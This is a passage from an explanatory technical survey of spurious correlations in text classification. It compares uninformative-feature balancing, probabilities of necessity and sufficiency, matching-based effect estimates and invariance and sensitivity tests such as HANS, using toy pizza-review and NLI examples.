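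A larger grammar has more words and constructions, and each adds a condition that must hold exactly. Eisenstein concludes that full UIF would be vanishingly rare in more realistic settings. In SNLI, full UIF would require every word to be equally likely to occur with each of the three labels.

Gardner and colleagues attribute the correlations to bias and priming in data collection. Eisenstein considers this too narrow, since reviewers who simply prefer "was delicious" to "wasn't disappointing" aren't biased in any reasonable sense. They disagree partly about the word "bias", because Gardner and colleagues include the popularity of "amazing" in film reviews among their examples. The rarity of UIF is a good reason not to treat every departure from balance as a defect in the data, but it is no objection to deliberately building a balanced test set, which Gardner and colleagues want for testing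 comprehension.

Even when each word is perfectly balanced across the labels, combinations of words can still predict the label. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, give a training set of four reviews in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs once with each label. A classifier can still label all four correctly by memorising the pairs, but it will then label "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". We could also balance pairs of words, then groups of three, and so on up to the length of the longest text, but then every complete text would be equally likely to have either label, and there would be nothing to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether balancing up to some intermediate level would remove all the spurious correlations and still keep enough to learn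 from.

### Why the counts cannot identify the dangerous words

Eisenstein recommends concentrating on features that meet both conditions, which are those that correlate with the label even though, under a plausible causal model, changing them would not change the true label. In the pizza reviews, the target meets both conditions, but the adjective does not. Correlation alone cannot establish the second condition, which requires knowledge of the language and the task. He says that without such knowledge, we cannot meaningfully define spuriousness or robustness.

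Suppose instead that β₊ and β₋ are both 0.8 and α is still 0.6. "Pizza" and "delicious" then each occur in 500 of the 1,000 reviews, and 400 of those 500 are favourable. Any statistic that compares one word with the label, such as a z-value, pointwise mutual information or an odds ratio, therefore gives both words the same score.

Counting whole sentences instead works in the toy language. All the reviews that say "was delicious" are favourable, whether they are about pizza or sushi, so once we know the rest of the sentence, knowing the target doesn't help us predict the label. But real reviews are long and almost never identical apart from one word, so we would need a statistical model to decide which ones are comparable, and that model would depend on further assumptions about which differences matter.

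*Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers* (2023) describes an algorithm that estimates from data how much each feature affects the label, then uses the estimates in training. But the algorithm needs a list of suspect features, which comes from either domain knowledge or an automated measure of each word's importance to a model's predictions. The automated measure would pick out "delicious" as readily as "pizza". Estimation can reduce how much we have to assume about the size of an effect, but someone still has to decide which effects to estimate and which other causes to account for.

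Schwartz and Stanovsky find that the usual definitions of "spurious" need judgement too. If it means a correlation that exists for no apparent reason, somebody has to decide whether "not" is a genuine sign of contradiction or an accident of the dataset. If it means one that doesn't generalise, they have to decide how much failure counts. Counting every correlated word as spurious avoids these judgements, but it treats "pizza" and "delicious" alike.

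### A procedure for real data

Nobody can write a complete causal model of English. Eisenstein suggests writing partial ones, which cover a single attribute and claim only what we know about it. For each correlation on the list:

1. Name the attribute. "Pizza" is a word, but the attribute we care about is the food under review, which also covers "calzone" and "the margherita".
2. List everything that could have produced its association with the label. This includes an effect on the label, a common cause and the selection of the texts.
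3. Write down a change to the attribute that would leave the true label of every text as it is, and any exceptions you can think of. If you wouldn't defend the statement to someone who knows the task, don't use it.

| Attribute | What could produce the association | Invariance of the true label |
|---|---|---|
| Food under review | Reviewers' tastes; an editor's selection | Replacing one food with another leaves the sentiment as it was |
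| Title of a film | Search engines returning favourable reviews of famous films | Replacing the title leaves the sentiment as it was, unless the review uses it as a comparison |
| A hospital's writing style | Hospitals differing in their patients and in how staff write | Reformatting a note leaves the diagnosis as it was |
| Negation in an NLI hypothesis | Its effect on meaning; workers using it to write contradictions | None for removing negation; replacing "not awake" with "asleep" leaves the label as it was |

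The film example comes from Joshi and colleagues, who stress that a feature often both affects the label and shares a common cause with it. Negation shows why step 2 should list every source. If we listed only the workers' habit of using negation to write contradictions, we might wrongly conclude that the label is invariant to negation. Listing only negation's effect on meaning might lead us to conclude that the correlation is harmless, although part of its strength comes from the workers' habit.

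Feder and colleagues distinguish two kinds of partial model, and the table contains both. A top-down model relates the text to facts about the document, such as its author or the hospital it came from. A bottom-up model describes how a small piece of language is produced, such as a writer choosing the two words of "San Francisco" together. Top-down models often need information the dataset doesn't contain. In their example, a developer wants the label to be invariant to dialect but knows only where each writer lives, which is an imperfect substitute.

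For the hospital example, it also helps to write down when the association would disappear. Feder and colleagues call a correlation spurious when some factor carries information about both the text and the label, and the factor's relation to the label is not guaranteed to hold elsewhere. Here that factor is the hospital, so writing style does not help predict the diagnosis among patients at the same hospital.

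### Where the argument is weakest

In the toy language, the target is irrelevant to sentiment by definition, but in real language it sometimes matters. Joshi and colleagues give the example "This movie was on a similar level as Titanic", where the praise depends on the title. Replacing it with the title of a notoriously bad film changes the sentiment. Invariance to film titles is therefore a good general rule, but a developer who enforces it without exceptions will teach a classifier to misread comparisons.

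The model also assumes that we know every cause. Feder and colleagues expect unobserved confounding almost everywhere in language, because a writer's intention shapes the whole text and the label usually concerns that same intention. In Joshi and colleagues' causal diagram, any word may affect the label, but they too assume that, once confounding is removed, a feature is independent of the other words that affect the label. They acknowledge that grammar makes this untrue in general. Both models treat the text as the cause of the label, but Eisenstein notes that the reverse may be more natural for some tasks.

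A combination of words can also predict the label when none of the words does so alone. Suppose reviewers praise pizza at lunch and sushi at dinner, and dislike them the other way round. "Pizza" and "lunch" may then each be uninformative although "pizza at lunch" strongly predicts praise, and the pairing of food and meal doesn't affect how the sentence expresses sentiment. A list of single words would miss this correlation, so correlation is a necessary sign of danger only if the list includes combinations. Eisenstein observes that UIF depends on what we count as a feature. In some languages a single word can express what takes a phrase in English, including its negation, so even a rule about single words would mean different things in different languages.

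The argument that invariance identifies the dangerous correlations also depends on what changes between datasets. Eisenstein argues that the frequencies of words and constructions vary between kinds of text, while the vocabulary and its meanings are fairly stable. A correlation that comes from reviewers' tastes is therefore fragile, while one that comes from the label's direct causes should fail only under more extreme changes, in which words change meaning. But β₊ and β₋ are frequencies too. If reviewers began to negate 80% of their complaints, β₋ would fall to 0.2 and P(positive | delicious) would drop from 0.82 to 0.53 without any word changing its meaning. Gardner and colleagues worry about this situation, and Eisenstein acknowledges it when he explains the appeal of UIF. A classifier that reads the copula and adjective together would be unaffected, but one that searches for "delicious"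 would not. So the fact that a word affects the label doesn't justify letting a classifier rely on the word alone.

### Who decides what the label is invariant to

If the invariances come from domain knowledge, people with different knowledge or aims may choose different ones. Feder and colleagues ask what it would mean to change a text from American to British English. "Colors" should become "colours", but "congress" should become "parliament" only if we think a writer's country influences the subject matter as well as the spelling. If annotators decide this by intuition, it is hard to say what the resulting invariance guarantees.

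Bell and Wang found the same problem in image classification. One photograph in a standard dataset shows a proud angler holding a fish and is labeled "tench", the fish's species. The dataset has no label for anglers, so researchers treat everything except the fish as irrelevant, though the photographer probably thought the angler mattered too. Bell and Wang conclude that relevance comes from how researchers interpret the task and isn't a property of the data. They cite a proposal to let parties with different interests, including developers and intended users, define the conditions under which a model is tested. This would at least reveal disagreements about what is relevant before anyone trains a model based on one view.

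Language models can now supply some of this knowledge. In Ravuru and Srivastava's pipeline, one model reads examples without their labels and proposes patterns that recur but aren't logically necessary for the task. Other models then rewrite the texts to remove a pattern and check whether the original label still applies. In an audit of 100 accepted rewrites, 94 had kept their original label. This is good evidence that the work doesn't always require a human expert. It still requires domain knowledge, which in this pipeline comes from the language models and the people who write their instructions.

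Ravuru and Srivastava exempt sentiment words because they are what a sentiment task measures, which agrees with the causal view of "delicious". But they also describe negation in NLI as logically independent of the relation between the two sentences. This is wrong, because adding "no" to "There are animals outdoors" changes the pair's label. An automated pipeline built on a mistaken invariance would repeat the mistake for every text it processes.

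### Why neither condition singles out negation

Much of this research began with the discovery that negation predicts contradiction in NLI, but Eisenstein admits that neither of his two conditions explains what is wrong with relying on negation. In his model, the copula "wasn't" and the adjective "delicious" have the same status. Both are informative unless the frequencies happen to balance, and the sentiment is not invariant to either. This conflicts with the intuition that a classifier should connect sentiment with the adjective, which is about sentiment, and not with the copula, which only reverses whatever follows it.

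We could collect reviews so that β₊ = β₋, which makes "wasn't" uninformative, or so that β₊ = 1 − β₋, which makes "delicious" uninformative, and nothing in the model favours either choice. Eisenstein suggests looking at many tasks at once and preferring explanations in which each feature directly informs only a few labels. "Delicious" would inform sentiment and little else, but negation can reverse the answer in almost any task, so this principle would count against linking it directly to any one label. He offers this as a possibility and did not test it.

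Joshi and colleagues take the admission further in a reply later the same year. They argue that neither condition is a suitable goal for a feature such as negation, because the true label depends on negation in ordinary language and negation need not be balanced there. They propose using the probabilities of necessity and sufficiency to measure how far the label depends on the feature and how far the feature alone is enough to produce the label. Someone must still judge edited texts, but these measures separate words that a classifier can ignore from words it must read in context.

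## Deciding whether a feature is irrelevant to the label or necessary for it

Researchers have called both directors' names and negation words spurious features, but a classifier can safely ignore only the names. Joshi and colleagues use two examples to show that researchers call features spurious for different reasons. The review "Spielberg's new film is brilliant" stays positive if we cover up the director's name. In NLI, the hypothesis "The differential will not grow" contradicts the premise "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time." If we cover up "not", we can no longer tell what the label is, because the missing word could be "soon".

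They call the name an irrelevant feature and "not" a necessary one. A classifier's prediction should stay the same when we change an irrelevant feature, but it should often change when we change a necessary one. They argue that many of the features researchers worry about, including negation and word overlap, are necessary.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Two probabilities describe how the true label depends on a feature. The probability of necessity (PN) is the share of texts with both the feature and the label that would lose the label if you changed the feature. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the share of texts with neither that would gain the label if you added the feature.

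For a single text, let xᵢ be the feature, x₋ᵢ the rest of the text and y the label. Y(Xᵢ = xᵢ) is the label the text would have if we set the feature to xᵢ. Then

PN(xᵢ, y | x₋ᵢ) = P(Y(Xᵢ ≠ xᵢ) ≠ y | Xᵢ = xᵢ, X₋ᵢ = x₋ᵢ, Y = y)

PS(xᵢ, y | x₋ᵢ) = P(Y(Xᵢ = xᵢ) = y | Xᵢ ≠ xᵢ, X₋ᵢ = x₋ᵢ, Y ≠ y).

Averaging over the texts in each group gives the feature's overall PN and PS. "Xᵢ ≠ xᵢ" does not specify what should replace the feature. Joshi and colleagues use a random word that fits the context, such as the title "Ip Man" in place of "Titanic".

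Both quantities predate their use on text. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) describes their use in medicine and law. PN is the probability that someone who was exposed to a hazard and fell ill would have stayed well without the exposure, which matters in a lawsuit. PS is the probability that a healthy person who was not exposed would have fallen ill if exposed, which matters to a policymaker deciding whether to allow the hazard.

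In the pizza reviews, "pizza" has a probability of necessity (PN) and a probability of sufficiency (PS) of 0 for the positive label, because exchanging one food for another never changes the sentiment. The values for "not" vary from text to text. If the premise is "The woman was happy" and the hypothesis is "The woman angrily remarked 'This will not work!'", the two contradict because of "angrily" and would still contradict without "not". In this pair, "not" therefore has a low PN for contradiction, although its average PN is high.

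We also have to compute PN and PS for each label, because a word with a PN and PS of 0 for one label may look irrelevant but have a high PS for another. Suppose no review uses negation. Removing "disgusting" from a positive review can't make it negative, and adding it to a negative review can't make it positive, so its PN and PS for the positive label are both 0. But adding it to a positive review will often make the review negative, so its PS for the negative label is high.

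### The doctor and the actor

Joshi and colleagues define the spuriousness of a feature as 1 − PS and call a feature spurious if this is above zero. They admit that this definition may be too strict, since context can alter the effect of almost any feature and so make it spurious. In practice, they would treat a feature with a high PS as non-spurious. They divide spurious features into irrelevant ones, which have a low PN, and necessary ones, which have a high PN.

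Their example of a feature with a high probability of sufficiency (PS) is the whole sentence "the movie is brilliant". Adding it to a neutral review will probably make the review positive. It might not do the same for a review full of complaints, where readers could take it as sarcasm.

Word overlap between premise and hypothesis is harder to classify than a name or a negation word, so they work through an example. The premise is "The doctor was paid by the actor", and the original hypothesis is in the top row:

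| Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|
| The actor paid the doctor. | Entailment |
| The teacher paid the doctor. | Neutral |
| The actor liked the doctor. | Neutral |
| The actor paid the guard. | Neutral |
| An actor paid the doctor. | Entailment |

Each of the other hypotheses replaces one word with a word that isn't in the premise. The label stays unchanged only when the replacement means nearly the same as the original. A random word that fits the sentence is rarely a synonym, so they conclude that overlap has a high PN for entailment. But overlap is not sufficient for entailment, since "The doctor paid the actor" uses only words from the premise and does not follow from it.

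The conclusion about PN depends on which replacements we choose. We can't lower the overlap without changing some words, and in the three neutral hypotheses the new words also change what happened. "The performer paid the physician" overlaps much less with the premise than the original hypothesis does, but the premise still entails it. If we always used synonyms, overlap would have a PN of about 0 and would count as irrelevant. The same is true of negation, since we can replace "not awake" with "asleep". A PN value therefore means little without a description of the edit.

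### A feature that is useless alone but not spurious

A simple artificial task shows a problem with defining spuriousness as 1 − PS. Let the label be A XOR B, which means that a text has the label 1 if it has exactly one of the features A and B. Changing B then flips the label of every text:

| A | B | Label | Label after changing B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 | 1 |
| No | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| Yes | No | 1 | 0 |
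| Yes | Yes | 0 | 1 |

Suppose a text has the label 1 when it contains exactly one of two features, A and B. To find the probability of necessity (PN) of B for the label 1, we start with texts that have B and the label 1. These texts lack A, so removing B changes the label to 0. To find the probability of sufficiency (PS), we start with texts that have neither B nor the label 1. These texts also lack A, so adding B changes the label to 1. Both probabilities are 1, so the spuriousness of B is 0. But if all four combinations of A and B are equally common, half of the texts with B have the label 1 and half have the label 0, so a classifier that uses only B can do no better than guess.

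Joshi and colleagues use a task like this in one of their experiments. The inputs are sequences of ten integers, and the label is 1 if either the first two integers are identical or the sequence contains a 2, but not both. They call the presence of a 2 a spurious feature with high PN, but its PS is also 1, so it isn't spurious by their own definition.

PS covers only texts without the label, so it ignores cases where adding a feature removes the label. For example, a text with A but not B already has the label 1, and adding B removes that label, but this doesn't lower the PS of B. A high PS means only that adding the feature usually produces the label where it was missing. This is weaker than the everyday meaning of "sufficient", which is that the feature guarantees the label whatever else the text contains.

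Tian and Pearl define a further quantity that makes up for this, the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS). It is the share of all texts that would have the label with the feature and lack it without the feature:

PNS = P(x, y) · PN + P(x′, y′) · PS,

where x′ and y′ mean that the feature and the label are absent. In the XOR task, a quarter of the texts have both B and the label 1, and a quarter have neither, so PNS is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. If the label simply copied B, PNS would be 1.

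In the 1,000 pizza reviews, the linking verb and the adjective combine in the same way. "Was" and "delicious" therefore both have a PN and a PS of 1 for the positive label, but PNS is 0.55 for "was" and 0.85 for "delicious". Writing "was" into every review would make only 55% of them positive. For "pizza", all three quantities are 0.

Under this check, we can still tell features that can be ignored from features that can't, because "pizza" scores 0 and both parts of the XOR score 1. But the check casts doubt on using PS to decide whether a feature is enough by itself. PNS, or the share of all texts that have the label after we add the feature, is a better guide to that.

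It also shows that the category of a word can depend on the format of the task. In a set of one-sentence reviews with two labels, adding "not" to a favourable review nearly always makes it unfavourable, so "not" has a high PS for the negative label and would not count as spurious. NLI has three labels, and negating an entailed hypothesis usually produces a contradiction, but negating a neutral one usually leaves it neutral. For example, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "No puppies are running to catch a stick" are both neutral if the premise mentions only two dogs in a field. If half of the texts without negation are entailments and half are neutral, the PS of "not" for contradiction is about 1/2.

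### Estimating PN by editing and relabelling

When reasoning alone can't settle whether a feature is necessary for the label, Joshi and colleagues propose hiding the feature and using a masked language model, which is trained to guess missing words, to replace it with something different. A person then reads the edited text and decides whether the label has changed. They tried this with RoBERTa-large on a random sample of 20 examples, which they labelled themselves. The estimated probability of necessity (PN) was 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for word overlap and 0 for punctuation.

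If each figure comes from 20 examples, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.58 to 0.92 for negation and from 0.48 to 0.85 for overlap. For punctuation, the true value could be as high as 0.14. These intervals separate punctuation from the other two features but are too wide to rank negation and overlap. The paper reports no estimates of PS, although its definition of a spurious feature depends on PS. PS could be estimated by reversing the method and adding the feature to texts that have neither the feature nor the label.

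Infilling can also underestimate how necessary a feature is, because the new word only has to differ from the old one. For example, the model may replace "not" with "never". The label then stays the same because the sentence still contains a negation, but the test counts this as evidence that negation is unnecessary.

The problem could be more serious for sentiment words. A model filling the blank in "The pizza was ___ and we'll be back next week" will probably produce "great" or "delicious", since the rest of the sentence is favourable. If the original word was "amazing", the label stays positive and the estimate of PN is low. An analyst might then wrongly conclude that "amazing" is irrelevant to sentiment. Asking for a replacement with a different meaning avoids this, but the person or model making the edit then has to identify which meanings matter. The problem affects PS less, because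 the edit puts "amazing" itself into an unfavourable review.

### Matching similar texts

Relabelling takes time, so researchers have also tried to estimate the effects of words from texts that already have labels. The Spielberg example comes from one of these attempts. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, looked for pairs of sentences in which different words appear in similar surroundings. They compared the five words on either side, using representations from the language model BERT to measure similarity. For each sentence s containing the word w, they found the most similar sentence s* without it and computed

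τ_w = (1/N) Σ (y_s − y_s*),

where N is the number of sentences with the word and each label y is 1 or −1.

For example, the method paired "it's refreshing to see a movie that", from a positive review, with "it's rare to see a movie that", from a negative one. This pair added 2 to the sum for "refreshing". The method also paired "under the direction of spielberg" with "under the direction of kevin", and both were positive, so the difference was 0. If most of a word's pairs have a difference of 0, the word probably has no effect of its own.

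The matches were too unreliable for τ alone to show whether a word was spurious or genuine. Wang and Culotta therefore had people label some of the words, then trained a second classifier to predict these labels from τ, the quality of the matches and several other statistics. They tested it on two sentiment datasets (film reviews and Kindle book reviews) and two datasets of toxic language (Wikipedia comments and tweets). People labelled between 113 and 264 words in each dataset.

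They measured success by AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random word of one kind above a random word of the other. Guessing would score 0.5. The classifier scored 0.657 on Kindle reviews, 0.686 on tweets, 0.776 on film reviews and 0.823 on Wikipedia comments. When they trained it on one dataset and applied it to the other for the same task, the scores ranged from 0.699 to 0.744. An analyst may therefore not have to mark new words for every dataset, but the classifier still misclassifies many words.

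In the classifier for film reviews, the average similarity of the matches carried more weight than τ, possibly because sentiment words tend to fill the same place in stock phrases, while names occur in more varied sentences. Many of the errors involved genuine words that were too rare to have good matches. People labelled words by whether they would expect them to help determine the label, all else being equal. The method therefore still depends on human judgement, which it extends from some words to others.

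Wang and Culotta's follow-up, *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals* (2020), searched only for matches with opposite labels. "This was an amazing book" and "This was a boring book" differ by little more than one word, so "amazing" and "boring" are probably responsible for the difference in label. The method accepted a word as causal if its best match had a similarity above 0.95. Most of the words it accepted were causal, but it missed many others. A close match with the opposite label is good evidence that a word affects the label, but a word may lack such a match only because the dataset is small.

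### Effects that shrink when words agree

Cheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations via Counterfactual Contrastive Learning*, found a problem with average effects that better matching would not solve. In "This movie is excellent and marvelous", removing "excellent" leaves "marvelous", and the review is still positive. The measured effect of "excellent" is then close to zero, although nobody would call it spurious. They grouped sentences from the Kindle reviews by how far the other sentiment words already leaned towards the same label as the word under study:

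| Lead of agreeing over opposing words | Average effect of a positive word | Average effect of a negative word |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.547 | −0.493 |
| 1 | 0.459 | −0.498 |
| 2 | 0.289 | −0.325 |
| 3 | 0.239 | −0.207 |

The effects fall by more than half from the top row to the bottom. An analyst who dismisses every word with a small average effect will therefore discard some real sentiment words, especially those that tend to occur together.

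Cheng and colleagues propose PN and PS instead, and show how to compute them from labelled data under two assumptions. One is that there is no confounding once we hold the rest of the sentence fixed. The other is monotonicity, which means that a word can push the label in only one direction. For a positive word x and the positive label y, their result for PN is equivalent to

PN = [P(y | x, rest) − P(y | x′, rest)] / P(y | x, rest).

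Under monotonicity, each text is positive with or without the word, negative with or without it, or positive only with it. P(y | x′, rest) is the share that is positive either way. Subtracting it from P(y | x, rest) leaves the share that is positive only with the word, and dividing by P(y | x, rest) gives that share as a fraction of the positive texts that contain the word. PS has the same numerator but divides by P(y′ | x′, rest), the share of texts without the word that are negative.

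PN alone doesn't solve the problem of "excellent and marvelous". Suppose that sentences with another positive word are positive 90% of the time without "excellent" and 98% of the time with it. The effect is 0.08, and PN is 0.08/0.98, which is also about 0.08. PS is 0.08/0.10, or 0.8. In the few sentences that are negative despite the other positive word, adding "excellent" usually makes the label positive. The high PS shows that "excellent" is relevant to the label, so a low PN is not enough to call a word irrelevant.

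Cheng and colleagues ranked words by a weighted sum of PN and PS, treated the highest-ranked as causal, and used the ranking to train sentiment classifiers. They used food reviews (17,273 samples), film reviews from IMDB (35,000) and short film-review texts from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (67,349). They trained three language models on each dataset and tested them on the other two. In these 18 comparisons, their method had the highest accuracy 14 times and beat ordinary training by 0.1 to 4.9 percentage points, with an average of 2. It came third when RoBERTa was trained on IMDB and tested on food reviews, although they write that it was always the best or second best.

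These gains may not be due to PN and PS, because the method also adds a term to the training objective. A more direct test is whether the ranking picks out the right words. For every dataset and model, the ranking had a higher AUC than four methods based on average effects. A language model supplied the correct answers and the researchers checked them by hand, so the test again relied partly on human judgement.

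An earlier workshop version gave a more mixed picture. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Limitations of Exploiting Causal Effects to Resolve Linguistic Spurious Correlations*, used the four datasets and hand-labelled words from Wang and Culotta's matching study. They measured what share of the words that each method removed were spurious according to the human labels:

| Method | Film reviews | Kindle | Wikipedia comments | Tweets |
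|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average effect | 0.348 | 0.445 | 0.421 | 0.625 |
| PN and PS | 0.393 | 0.454 | 0.289 | 0.611 |
| Average effect, with word classifier | 0.315 | 0.370 | 0.553 | 0.736 |
| PN and PS, with word classifier | 0.461 | 0.412 | 0.632 | 0.750 |

PN and PS did better in six of the eight comparisons, though sometimes only slightly, and did much worse on Wikipedia comments without the word classifier. On Kindle reviews, no method scored above 0.454. People had marked 119 of the 219 labelled Kindle words as spurious, so a random draw from those words would be right about 54% of the time.

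The assumptions are also harder to satisfy than they look. To find comparable sentences, the workshop version compressed each sentence into at most 50 numbers, then fitted one simple classifier to sentences with the word and another to sentences without it. The estimate is confounded again if the compression loses something that affects both the choice of word and the label, but keeping everything may leave no comparable sentences.

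The monotonicity assumption fails for negation, because "not" can change the label in either direction. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their formulas no longer give exact values when monotonicity fails. The method is therefore least suitable for the kind of feature that led Joshi and colleagues to introduce PN into this debate.

### Why "pizza" can look necessary

The formula becomes dangerous if we don't hold the rest of the text fixed. Tian and Pearl show that, with no confounding at all and with monotonicity, PN can be computed from two conditional probabilities:

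PN = [P(y | x) − P(y | x′)] / P(y | x).

The excess risk ratio is easy to calculate from counts, but it can make an irrelevant feature look necessary for the label. In the pizza example, 80% of the reviews about pizza are favourable, compared with 20% of those about sushi. The ratio is (0.8 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0.75, which would mean that three quarters of the favourable pizza reviews owe their sentiment to the word "pizza". The true share is 0. Courts have often accepted a doubling of risk as a criterion for legal responsibility, and "pizza" would meet that criterion because pizza reviews are four times as likely to be favourable as sushi reviews.

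The formula fails in the other direction for the words that matter:

| Word | P(positive, word) | P(positive, opposite) | PN from the formula | True PN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delicious | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.86 | 1 |
| Pizza | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Was | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 1 |

The first two columns of numbers give the share of favourable reviews among those with the word and among those with its alternative ("disappointing", "sushi" or "wasn't"). For "pizza", the error comes from confounding, because the people who wrote about sushi were describing a food they liked less. For "was", the main problem is that monotonicity fails, since the word makes reviews with "delicious" favourable and reviews with "disappointing" unfavourable. If half of the reviews of each sentiment used negation, there would be no confounding for "was" or "delicious", but the formula would give a PN of 0 for both,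 when the true value is 1. Without monotonicity, the formula gives only a lower bound on PN.

Joshi and colleagues make a related mistake in the other direction by writing that a feature with no effect in any context leaves the label uniformly distributed. The word "pizza" has no effect in any context, yet 80% of the reviews that contain it are favourable. Their statement holds only if there is no confounding and the labels are equally common overall.

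Cheng and colleagues hold the rest of the sentence fixed, which gives the right answer for "pizza" in this small language. For reviews that say "was delicious", the formula gives (1 − 1)/1 = 0.

Edited reviews can also correct the error. If confounding is present but monotonicity holds, Tian and Pearl's formula is

PN = [P(y) − P(y | do(x′))] / P(x, y).

Half of all the reviews are favourable, half would still be favourable if we wrote "sushi" into every one, and 40% are favourable reviews of pizza. If we assume monotonicity, the probability of necessity (PN) is therefore (0.5 − 0.5)/0.4 = 0. Without that assumption, the same totals show only that PN is between 0 and 0.25. We can estimate PN more precisely by comparing each review's label before and after the edit.

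### What judgement can settle and what needs relabelled edits

Joshi and colleagues think that knowledge of the task is often enough to tell whether PN and PS are high or low. A single example is sometimes all that an analyst needs:

- Does the label ever depend on the feature? One text whose label changes with the feature proves that it does. "There are no animals outdoors" does this for negation.
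- Does the feature guarantee the label? One text with the feature and a different label proves that it doesn't, as "The doctor paid the actor" does for overlap.
- Is there any plausible way for the feature to matter? For exclamation marks at the end of an NLI hypothesis, it is hard to think of one.

We need a sample of edited reviews, not just examples, to estimate how often a feature affects the label. We know that a film title can affect the sentiment of a review that uses it as a comparison, for instance, but not whether this happens in one review out of ten or one out of a thousand. We also need a sample for words that are descriptive in some reviews and critical in others, such as "free" or "animated", and for features like overlap and length that we can't change without changing other things. In those cases it helps to try several kinds of edit and report the results separately.

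To estimate PN for a label, an analyst should draw a random sample of texts that have the feature and the label. PS requires a separate sample of texts that have neither. The annotators shouldn't know the original labels, and some of the texts they read should be unedited. If they disagree with the original label on 10% of the unedited texts, a changed label on 10% of the edited texts is no evidence that the edits had an effect.

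Joshi and colleagues list the effort this work requires as a limitation, and showing that a feature is irrelevant takes the most. If none of 20 edits to the feature changes the label, the probability of necessity (PN) could still be above 10%. To show with 95% confidence that PN is below 1%, an analyst needs about 300 edits, none of which changes the label.

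## Editing texts to see whether the classifier relies on a feature

Once we know whether a feature is irrelevant to the true label or necessary for it, we can test whether a trained classifier treats it that way by editing texts and comparing the predictions before and after. Joshi and colleagues point out that the two kinds of feature need different edits. Any change in the prediction when we replace a film title is a fault. But a good classifier has to use the word "not", so a change in the prediction when we remove it doesn't show whether the classifier handles the word correctly.

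### Invariance tests and sensitivity tests

In an invariance test, we change a feature that is irrelevant to the label and leave the rest of the text alone. The true label stays the same, so the prediction should too.

In a sensitivity test, we keep the feature and change its context so that the true label changes. The prediction should change too. This test suits necessary features. For example, we could keep "not" in a review and replace "good" with "bad". A classifier that predicts a negative label whenever it finds "not" will predict a negative label both times.

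In both tests, a failure means at least one of the two predictions is wrong, because either the prediction or the true label changed, but not both.

We can try both tests on the 1,000 pizza reviews with three simple classifiers. The first predicts a positive label if the review contains "pizza", the second does so if it contains "delicious", and the third combines the linking verb with the adjective. The table gives the number of predictions that change when we exchange two words in every review:

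| Classifier | Accuracy | Pizza and sushi | Delicious and disappointing | Was and wasn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches for "pizza" | 80% | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Searches for "delicious" | 85% | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Combines verb and adjective | 100% | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| (True label) | | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Swapping the foods is an invariance test, and only the first classifier fails it. Swapping "was" and "wasn't" is a sensitivity test for the adjective, because the adjective stays the same while the label changes. The second classifier fails this test on every review. Swapping the adjectives would not have revealed this failure, because the second classifier responds to that swap exactly as the third does.

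The first classifier also fails the sensitivity test, although it doesn't use the adjective. A failure therefore shows that the classifier missed something in the context, but not which word it relied on instead. To find that word, we have to look at the predictions. The second classifier labels all 550 reviews containing "delicious" as positive, while the first labels only the 380 about pizza as positive.

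Passing a test can also be misleading. A classifier that labels every review positive will pass every invariance test, so we have to read the results alongside its accuracy.

Joshi and colleagues give two reasons why a classifier might ignore the context of a necessary feature. The training data may be confounded, for example if "not" appears in every negative review and no positive ones. Even if the data are not confounded, the classifier may not have learned how the feature combines with other words, as when it can't handle double negation.

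### HANS and why challenge sets disagree

A challenge set is a collection of test texts built to expose a particular fault. One of the best known for NLI is HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), a sensitivity test for word overlap that McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen released in 2019. A classifier trained on MultiNLI may learn to predict entailment whenever the hypothesis reuses the premise's words, because that prediction is often correct in MultiNLI. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) quotes a training example in which the premise "Finally she turned back to him" entails the hypothesis "She turned to him".

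HANS has 30,000 pairs, which its makers generated from templates. The hypothesis always uses words from the premise, but half of the pairs are not entailments. These belong to three groups:

- Lexical overlap: the hypothesis rearranges the premise's words. "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor."
- Subsequence: the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise. "The judge behind the lawyer slept" does not entail "The lawyer slept."
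- Constituent: the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise. "If the lawyer slept, the judge left" does not entail "The lawyer slept."

HANS does not distinguish neutral pairs from contradictions, so researchers count either prediction as non-entailment.

In 2022, Joshi and colleagues trained two models on MultiNLI and tested them on HANS and on a second set of pairs. The second set came from MultiNLI's own development data and contained pairs in which more than 80% of the hypothesis's words also appear in the premise. They measured accuracy separately for pairs that are entailments and pairs that aren't:

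| Model | HANS, entailed | HANS, not entailed | MultiNLI, entailed | MultiNLI, not entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 99.2% | 12.9% | 96.4% | 82.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 99.9% | 56.2% | 97.1% | 93.6% |

RoBERTa-large seems to rely heavily on overlap when tested on HANS, but hardly at all when tested on the MultiNLI pairs.

A sensitivity test that changes the label but keeps the word overlap has to change something else, which the classifier must also understand. In HANS, this may be a passive, as in "The senators were helped by the managers", or an adverb, as in "Probably the artists saw the authors". Such sentences are rare in MultiNLI, so a low score on HANS can come from reliance on overlap, unfamiliar grammar, or both.

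The MultiNLI pairs may make the model look better than it is. If at most one word in five is new and the hypothesis still doesn't follow, the new word may well be "not" or "never". A classifier that treats these words as signs of contradiction would label the pair correctly for the wrong reason.

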